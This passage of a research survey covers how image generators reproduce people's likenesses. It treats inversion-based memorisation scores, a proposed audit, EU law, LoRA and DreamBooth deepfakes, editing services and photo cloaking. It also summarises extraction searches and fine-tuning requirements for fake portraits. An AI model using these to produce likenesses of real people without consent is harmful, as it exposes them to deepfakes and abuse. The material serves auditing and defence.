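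Face-recognition networks are more common in tests of portrait generators that take a face as input. *PIU* (2026) uses ArcFace to score both the person the model should forget and the people it should keep, and separately measures whether the faces are clear enough to recognise. *IREU* (2026) compares generated portraits with the photographs used for unlearning, unseen photographs of the same person and photographs of other people. It also asks 54 participants whether portraits from before and after unlearning show the same person. These generators receive the face as input, so a low similarity score means that the model no longer reproduces that face, whether or not it had ever learned that person.

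## Turning inversion results into a risk estimate

After erasure with the ESD method, a learned embedding still produced Taylor Swift's face in 76% of cases. That figure applies to a celebrity the model could generate before erasure, a tester with access to the model's weights, and one celebrity detector. Any such estimate depends on the test conditions, so this one doesn't measure how likely the same model is to produce a private person's likeness.

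### What an estimate must specify

| Condition | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whom the figure describes | Adults with at least ten public photographs |
| Access | What the searcher can use | The model's weights and five photographs of the person |
| Search budget | What the search may change, and for how long | One token embedding, for 200 steps |
| Attempts | How many pictures the searcher may generate afterwards | 100 pictures in five new scenes |
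| Match | What counts as a likeness | At least one picture above a threshold with a false match rate of 0.001 |

For a given group of people and type of access, the match rate is

$$R(b,n)=\Pr\Big(\max_{1\le j\le n}s_j(b)\ge\tau\Big)$$

where $b$ is the search budget, $n$ is the number of pictures, $s_j(b)$ is the face-match score of picture $j$ after a search with that budget, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Generating more pictures can raise this rate but never lower it, so two audits of the same model can report very different risks if one generates four pictures per person and the other a hundred.

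None of the studies discussed so far specifies all five conditions for likenesses. Alper and colleagues come closest. They use a face matcher, with altered names as controls, but they type names instead of running a search, and they set no threshold for a match. Kowalczuk and colleagues fix the number of steps and attempts, but they look for copies of whole pictures. InvMM, the closest published score based on inversion, also measures copying.

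### How InvMM scores a picture

*An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces InvMM, which is designed to measure memorisation without generating millions of pictures and checking each for copies. Given one picture, InvMM searches for starting noise that makes the model reproduce it. The score measures how far that noise has to depart from ordinary noise.

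Normally, each number in the starting noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. InvMM gives each number its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, which together define a noise distribution $q$. The objective is

$$\min_q\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(q)=1$$

Here $S(q)$ is the probability that noise drawn from $q$ leads to a copy of the picture, as judged by the copy detector SSCD. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. In this case it equals

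$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

A number that keeps its normal mean and variance adds nothing to the score. Moving its mean to 1 adds 0.5, and reducing its variance to 0.25 adds about 0.32. A low score means that nearly ordinary noise reproduces the picture, which Ma and colleagues interpret as heavy memorisation.

If $q$ could have any shape, the score would translate directly into a probability. Suppose ordinary noise reproduces the picture with probability $p$. The best $q$ would then be ordinary noise restricted to the draws that reproduce the picture, and its divergence would be $-\ln p$. A picture with a 1% chance of appearing would score about 4.6. Because InvMM allows only normal distributions, its score can be higher than this, which makes the picture seem harder to obtain than it is.

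Because the search can't optimise $S(q)$ directly, it minimises a version of the diffusion loss plus a weighted penalty for the divergence. The algorithm halves the penalty's weight if the loss stops improving and otherwise raises the weight slightly. It stops when test pictures copy the target. If that doesn't happen within the allowed steps (2,000 by default), the score is infinite.

For a text-to-image model, InvMM searches for a prompt at the same time. It learns a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of 75 positions, then gives the text encoder a weighted average of the token embeddings for each position. These averages can't be as far from real words as Textual Inversion's vectors, but they are still soft prompts. According to the 2025 supplement to *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, replacing the averages with real tokens at the chosen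 setting produced completely unrelated pictures.

The score penalises unusual noise but not unusual prompts. Even an ideal score would therefore give only the probability that someone who already had the optimised prompt would generate a copy. Most users could not find or type that prompt.

### What InvMM detects

Ma and colleagues tested InvMM on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 76 pictures known to be heavily memorised and 50 ordinary training pictures. Using a prompt found by search, InvMM had an AUC of 0.994 and identified 84.2% of the memorised pictures at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, which effectively allowed no false positives because one in 50 would be 2%. With the original captions, InvMM and the ordinary diffusion loss both separated the two groups perfectly, so InvMM's main advantage on this model is that it does not need the caption.

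Another test used 50 pictures that appear many times in the training data but that their own captions do not reproduce. InvMM found prompts that reproduced some of them. For several, the hard-prompt method GCG also found strings of real tokens that worked. A search counted as successful if at least one of eight generated pictures had an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5. One string included the fragments "space", "moonshouldn" and "teamusa". Typed text can therefore reproduce a training picture even when the picture's own caption does not.

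The results for faces are less convincing. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on only 250 celebrity portraits for four times as long as usual. Among 10,000 pictures generated at random, they found copies of 181 of the portraits. They compared these with the 181 portraits that had the lowest InvMM scores. They reported an overlap of 0.567, which is the number of portraits in both sets divided by the number in either.

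The researchers took such overlaps as agreement between the two tests, but this one is no better than chance. Two random sets of 181 from the same 250 portraits would share about $181^2/250=131$, an overlap of $131/(362-131)=0.567$. InvMM did much better on other data, with an overlap of 0.817 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 1.0 on LAION. But on CIFAR-10 they had corrected some scores by hand because SSCD often misjudged such small pictures.

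InvMM can also give low scores to pictures outside the model's training set. On a model trained on 6,000 FFHQ portraits, some portraits outside the training set scored lower than some inside it, and the model reproduced those outside portraits almost exactly. Ma and colleagues conclude that memorisation differs from membership of the training set. Another possible explanation is that the fitted noise supplied much of each unfamiliar face. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that any picture can be inverted in Stable Diffusion, and they treat pictures that fail to invert under their settings as insignificantly memorised.

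Ma and colleagues' 2025 conference version presents InvMM as an auditing tool for developers, who can use it to help find individual pictures at risk of being copied. InvMM tests whether a model can copy one picture, not whether it can show the person in a new scene, so it does not measure likeness-generation risk. *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation* offers a method for people who want to check a personal picture without knowing its caption, but it has the same limitation.

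### An audit for likeness

The following audit combines parts of existing studies with standard statistical methods. It is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. Recruit targets who agree that the auditor may generate, score and store pictures of them. They should range from unknown to famous. In the NAMESAKES data, the correlation between a person's Wikipedia page views and how well a model drew them was only 0.36 to 0.53, so fame is a poor substitute for a test.
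2. Recruit controls whose photographs cannot have been in the training data. Match them to the targets on age, sex, ethnicity and the quality of their photographs.
3. Add some people the model clearly draws well from their names. If the search misses them, a failure to find anyone else means little.
4. Divide each person's photographs into two sets, taken on different days and in different clothes. Use one set for the inversion and keep the other for scoring.
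5. Run the same search for everyone, with the same starting word and settings, and save the result at several budgets chosen in advance.
6. Put each result into prompts for new scenes and generate a fixed number of pictures from fresh noise. Count a picture as a failure if it ignores the scene and repeats the portrait.
7. Compare the generated faces with the second set of photographs, using a face matcher that played no part in the search.
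8. Plot the share of targets and the share of controls who match at each budget.

Finding controls is the hardest part, because a likeness test needs people who are absent from the training data altogether. A photograph taken after the model's release cannot be in that data, which is enough for a test of copying, but older photographs of the same person might be. If the training data is public, the auditor can search it with a face matcher. Otherwise, the best candidates may be people with almost no photographs online, although friends or employers could have posted some without their knowledge. Any controls the model has learned will raise the control rate and make the model look safer than it is.

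Synthetic faces avoid this problem, but they could be unusually easy for the model under test to reproduce if it and the face generator were trained on similar data.

The auditor also has to set the matching threshold using generated pictures. One way is to compare the pictures generated for each participant with photographs of other participants of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Every match in this comparison is false, so the auditor can raise the threshold until false matches are as rare as intended.

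Because a likeness depends on recognition, people should check a sample of the results. The auditor could show a generated picture to somebody who knows the participant and ask which of six photographs of similar-looking people shows the same person. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in six.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests 100 targets and 100 controls in this way, generates 100 pictures per person at each budget, and counts a person as matched if at least one picture passes the threshold. The results in this example are invented.

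| Search steps | Targets matched | Controls matched | Excess (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 9 | 29 | 18 to 40 |
| 200 | 62 | 11 | 51 | 40 to 62 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 47 | 34 | 22 to 46 |
| 5,000 | 93 | 88 | 5 | −3 to 13 |

If the auditor had chosen 200 steps in advance as the main budget, the result would be an excess of 51 points. The interval comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

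$$0.62-0.11\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}+\frac{0.11\times0.89}{100}}=0.51\pm0.11$$

This interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part, not for unsuitable controls or a badly chosen threshold. It would also be invalid if the auditor looked at all four rows and then reported the one with the largest excess.

At 5,000 steps, the 93% match rate for targets means little, because 88% of the controls match too.

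Some controls would match even if the search had no effect. If the false match rate is 0.001 and the pictures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 matches is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}=0.095$$

or 9.5%. Nearly all of the 11 control matches at 200 steps could therefore come from generating so many pictures. Pictures made from one embedding tend to show similar faces, which makes them less than fully independent and can lower this figure. A threshold with a false match rate of 0.0001 would reduce it to about 1%. Requiring two matching pictures instead of one would reduce it to about 0.5% with independent pictures, but would help less if they all showed the same face.

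Most matches can be false even when the excess is 51 points. Suppose the auditor tests 10,000 members of the public, of whom the model has learned 100. If the search finds all 100 and also matches 11% of the others, it will produce 100 genuine matches and 1,089 false ones, so only about 8% of the matches will be genuine. A match is much more likely to be genuine for an actor with thousands of published photographs than for somebody with three.

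Finding no matches in 300 independent trials is still compatible with a true match rate $r$ of up to roughly 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none, $(1-r)^{300}$, is about 5%. If the 300 pictures show 30 people ten times each, the trials are not independent. The auditor has then tested only 30 people, and up to about 10% of people like them could still produce a match in ten pictures.

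### What ordinary users could obtain

A name test tends to understate what ordinary users can get from a model, because other phrases may produce a person's face when the name does not. Users also try more than one prompt. A test that generates four pictures from one prompt can miss a likeness that appears once in fifty attempts.

An unrestricted soft prompt tends to overstate the risk of likeness generation, because the search can supply the face itself. Also, someone using a website that accepts only text can't enter the resulting vectors. The overstatement is smaller for openly released models, where one skilled person can run the search and share the embedding as a small file.

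An audit can report several match rates instead of choosing one kind of prompt:

| Input | Whom it represents | Likely error for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | A casual user | Too low |
| Descriptions and searched hard prompts | A persistent user who can type anything | Too low if the search is weak, too high if it needs thousands of attempts |
| One optimised token embedding | A skilled user of an open model | Too high |
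| The full encoder output | A researcher testing what the weights can produce | Much too high |

The rates are comparable only if they use the same number of pictures and the same threshold. The sampler's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture, should also stay fixed. Ma and colleagues found that raising it could turn a loose resemblance into a copy, and they counted a picture as reproducible if any setting from 1 to 7 worked. That is reasonable for a worst-case test, but it gives the searcher seven chances, and a casual user might have only one.

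### Choosing a budget under EU law

European data protection law gives auditors some guidance on how much effort to allow for a search. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, explains in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. If it does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not apply to the model itself.

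Under the Opinion, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data must be insignificant, whether someone extracts it directly from the model or obtains it through queries. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The EDPB lists factors that an audit can address, but it does not specify a number of search steps or an acceptable probability.

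| Factor in the Opinion | What a likeness audit could report |
|---|---|
| The training data, model and training procedure | How many photographs of the person the data contains, and how many are duplicates |
| How the developer releases the model | Whether outsiders can use the weights or only submit prompts |
| Additional information a person may have | Whether the search needs a name, a caption or photographs |
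| The cost and time of getting that information | How easily someone could find suitable photographs |
| Available technology and its development | The search method, hardware, running time and date of the test |

Reasonable effort depends on who might carry out the search. A ten-hour search with PH2P may be too slow for an auditor but not for someone obsessed with one person. A search budget based on the auditor's convenience could therefore be too small, but one large enough to reproduce any face is also unsuitable. The excess over controls at a realistic budget is closer to the question in the Opinion.

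However, an average match rate is not enough to show that a model is anonymous, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. A model might draw almost no private individuals and still produce a recognisable image of an actor from her name. Such a model would be hard to call anonymous, and showing this would not require inversion. Even a match rate of 1% may be too high, since it would mean 10,000 people if the training data included a million.

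The risk estimate also depends on how people can access the model. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, and it accepts that a public model may need more testing than one only employees can use. A filter that blocks names can make it harder to obtain a likeness through a website, but it does not protect against someone who has the weights.

Passing an audit has limited legal value. The EDPB says a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it included. The documents the EDPB lists as relevant cover the test results and who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer failed to meet its duty of accountability.

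In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and invited comments until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the final version is meant to replace the 2014 guidance on which Opinion 28/2024 partly relies. The draft takes a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) notes that the draft takes account of the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. If the same reasoning applies to image models, an audit should report results separately for people who have the weights and people who can only type prompts.

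Lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR itself, through a proposal called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

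## Making a likeness of someone the model never learned

Even if an audit finds that a model matches private individuals no more often than it matches controls, anyone with photographs of those individuals could still make convincing fakes of them. They could train the model further on the photographs, which adds the faces to its weights, or give a photograph to a system that edits pictures or copies faces from reference images.

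### Adding a face to the weights

Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of new pictures. DreamBooth, a standard method for a single subject, uses three to five photographs with a caption that combines a rare string and an ordinary noun, such as "a photo of sks person". It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{\text{pr}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

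The first term is the diffusion loss on the person's photographs, with the caption $c$. The second is the same loss on pictures of other people, with a general caption $c_{\text{pr}}$ such as "a photo of a person". The second term's weight, $\gamma$, controls how strongly training discourages the model from drawing the new face whenever someone asks for a person. Textual Inversion also minimises the first term, but it can change only one word's vector.

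*Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ten people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The average face-match score was 0.258 for Textual Inversion and 0.498 for DreamBooth, which used four photographs per person. A soft prompt can therefore give a poor likeness of someone whom fine-tuning captures well. The model may already have learned some of these celebrities, so the scores might be lower for people it hasn't learned.

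A lighter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. If $W$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, whereas $B$ with eight columns and $A$ with eight rows have 12,288 in total. The corrections so fit in a small separate file, which other people can download and add to their own copies of the model.

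Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a service that does the training for its customers. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found online guidance recommending 20 to 30 pictures for a FLUX LoRA, and a tutorial advertising training in as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The imitation-threshold study put the number of pictures far higher, at about 250 for a politician, but someone fine-tuning a model on one person can show it the same few photographs hundreds of times.

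### How widely people share these models

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRAs. In a separate sample of Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site, the researchers used model names and descriptions to identify 2,083 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women.

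The "Celebrity" tag also covered people with small audiences, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,804 users who uploaded such models, about half shared only one, while one user shared 975. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures, so these figures show how many models were available and how often people downloaded them, not how good the likenesses were.

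FLUX's reputed weakness at drawing celebrities from their names gives people little protection. In the sample, 29% of the FLUX variants were made to depict real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Users may have made these variants because the base model could not draw the people they wanted. FLUX was also newer and produced better pictures, which could explain its popularity.

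Some users paid others to make such models or pictures. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 paid requests that users posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323 of these, or about 7%, were for depictions of real people, most often female celebrities.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already begun to archive the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July. Later that month, journalists at Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of such models, and the company removed some but not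 all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

No later count is comparable to the 2024 count of 34,439. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 935 models of real people on eight sites, using data up to May 2026. They searched for keywords associated with harmful uses, so they would have missed many models labelled only with a person's name. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the number of models of real people has fallen. For 16 of the 935 models, the description named a social media creator as the subject and said the training pictures came from that person's accounts.

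### Taking the face from a photograph

Image-editing and reference-image systems don't need training on the person. The system encodes a photograph supplied with the written request and uses the result to guide generation. An edit can leave much of the original picture intact, including the face. A reference-image system can place the face in a new scene, for example by using an adapter that feeds facial features into the image network. In both cases, the model's weights stay the same, and the user needs only one suitable photograph and access to the system.

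Major companies now offer this as an ordinary feature. When OpenAI released GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025, it advertised that edits keep "facial likeness consistent". According to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, adult users can upload several pictures and ask for a new one based on them. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that Gemini can also use a user's Google Photos library, with their permission, to depict people close to them.

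Many celebrity fakes come from edits of this kind. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (November 2026), Harrison Dupré traced a series of viral pictures on X to real photographs. The people posting them had made celebrities look ill or pregnant, or had given them new partners. One picture put a singer's face on a photograph of an actress. Another replaced a singer's fiancé with an invented woman in the same clothes. Harrison Dupré describes many accounts but doesn't estimate what share of all celebrity fakes are edits.

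These systems work on people the model has never learned. In June 2026, AI Forensics tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Seven of nine undressed the person in a supplied picture. AI Forensics used an AI-generated person to limit harm, so the models are very unlikely to have learned that face in training. It did not measure how well the edits preserved the face.

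The organisation also monitored requests to such demonstrations and classed 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found that 109 of the 155 face-swapping phone apps they tested from Apple's and Google's stores could produce fake nudes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Google allow

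Neither OpenAI nor Google bans all pictures of real people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit impersonation, non-consensual intimate content, and using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of a politician might therefore be acceptable where a realistic fake photograph would not be. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google runs automated and human checks for misuse, which includes using someone's image without consent.

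OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that, without safeguards, the new model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. The company checks the written request, any uploaded pictures, and the finished image before the user sees it. On prompts designed to produce forbidden content, 1.09% of attempts with the main model produced an unsafe picture that the checks missed. The rate for sexual content was 0.52%.

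OpenAI gives no separate rate for real people's likenesses. It groups compromising depictions of them with religious satire and other subjects, and the rate for that whole category was 1.64%. Consent is also hard to check because an ordinary portrait looks the same whether or not its subject agreed to the upload.

OpenAI's rules also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside auditor may need permission to run a likeness test on its service. An auditor can test openly released models freely, but someone who runs one on their own computer can avoid a service's checks.

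### Changing photographs to spoil the training

People can also try to protect their photographs before publishing them. The usual method, cloaking, adds a faint pattern meant to disrupt fine-tuning. Whoever makes the pattern doesn't know which model someone might later use, so they design it against a substitute model they can train themselves.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues' Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics (HAA) does this by repeating two steps. It first changes the pattern to increase

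$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{DreamBooth}}+\lambda L_{\text{picture}}+\beta L_{\text{face}}$$

and then trains the substitute model on the altered photographs, so that the next pattern has to defeat a model that has adapted to the last one. The first term is the DreamBooth loss. The other two come from networks trained to predict which pictures people find attractive, and they increase as the generated picture and the face in it look worse. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel keeps the pattern faint.

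Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth on protected and unprotected photographs from CelebA-HQ. The table gives the results for the prompt "a photo of sks person". The weaker pattern could change each pixel by at most 40% as much as the standard one could.

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Face similarity | Pictures with a detectable face (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four unprotected | 0.498 | 100 |
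| Four protected | 0.117 | 28 |
| Three protected, one unprotected | 0.290 | 63 |
| Four with the weaker pattern | 0.220 | 43 |
| Weaker pattern, then JPEG compression | 0.254 to 0.269 | 81 to 94 |
| Weaker pattern, then blurring | 0.302 to 0.349 | 64 to 91 |
| Weaker pattern, then DiffPure | 0.375 | 91 |

The drop from 0.498 to 0.117 exaggerates how much the faces changed, because the researchers gave a picture a similarity of 0 if software could not find a face in it. If they applied this rule throughout, the pictures in which it found a face had an average similarity of about $0.117/0.281=0.42$. On the other dataset, VGGFace2, the same calculation gives 0.25 with protection and 0.48 without it, so the remaining faces there looked much less like the person.

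Someone who wants a fake can generate many pictures and keep the best. If 28% still contain a face, a hundred attempts would yield about 28 to choose from. Many of these may be too distorted to use, but the average score doesn't show how good the best one is.

Processing the photographs weakened the protection without removing it. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, made faces detectable again in most pictures but raised the average similarity only slightly. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, reversed just over half of the reduction in similarity. The researchers ran this test only with the weaker pattern, so the standard one might survive better. They were also testing their own method, so independent checks would be useful.

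Leaving just one of the four photographs unprotected raised similarity from 0.117 to 0.290, which is a serious problem for anyone whose pictures are already online. The pattern also transferred poorly to newer models, with similarities of 0.343 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.375 on FLUX. Wang and colleagues give no scores for unprotected photographs on those models, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the pattern helped.

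Each new photograph normally needs its own pattern. Teng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Cloak*, found that existing patterns gave much less protection to other photographs of the same person, so they designed one reusable pattern per person. Their method fine-tunes a model on a few photographs and uses a soft-prompt search to optimise an embedding for each one. The average and spread of these embeddings represent other pictures the person might publish. The method then searches for a single pattern that disrupts the model's noise predictions across that range.

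Making a cloak can take more graphics memory than training a deepfake model. HAA used about 30 GB, while 24 GB is advertised as enough to train a LoRA. Neither HAA nor ID-Cloak is designed to stop an editing system from altering a single photograph. Cloaks also can't protect pictures that somebody else took and published.

### Laws on images and services

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers "digital forgeries", including altered versions of real photographs, if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic images. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

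The EU's ban targets the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, and the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both laws apply whether the model had learned the person's face or the user supplied it. That distinction matters under Opinion 28/2024, which concerns personal data that a model retains from training. Most of the fakes Harrison Dupré describes are not intimate images, so they fall outside both the Act and the EU ban, but they may still cause reputational harm or break other laws.

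### Separating the model's part from the user's

Inversion can still help show what the model itself contributed to a fake. An auditor would run the search for the person and for matched controls on the base model, without a LoRA or a reference photograph. If the search reproduces the person's likeness no better than the controls' likenesses, the likeness in the fake most likely came from the user's photographs.

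Whether the model learned the face affects who can prevent further fakes. A developer can remove a learned face from the next model's training data or try to erase it from the current model. Neither step would stop someone from adding the face again with a LoRA or uploading a photograph to an editing service. Restricting such LoRAs is a matter for the sites that host them.

Sometimes both the model and the user contribute to a likeness. A model that has partly learned an actor's face might need fewer photographs, or less fine-tuning, to draw him convincingly. An auditor could measure this by fine-tuning the model in the same way on the actor and on matched strangers, then comparing how quickly their face-match scores rise on held-out photographs.
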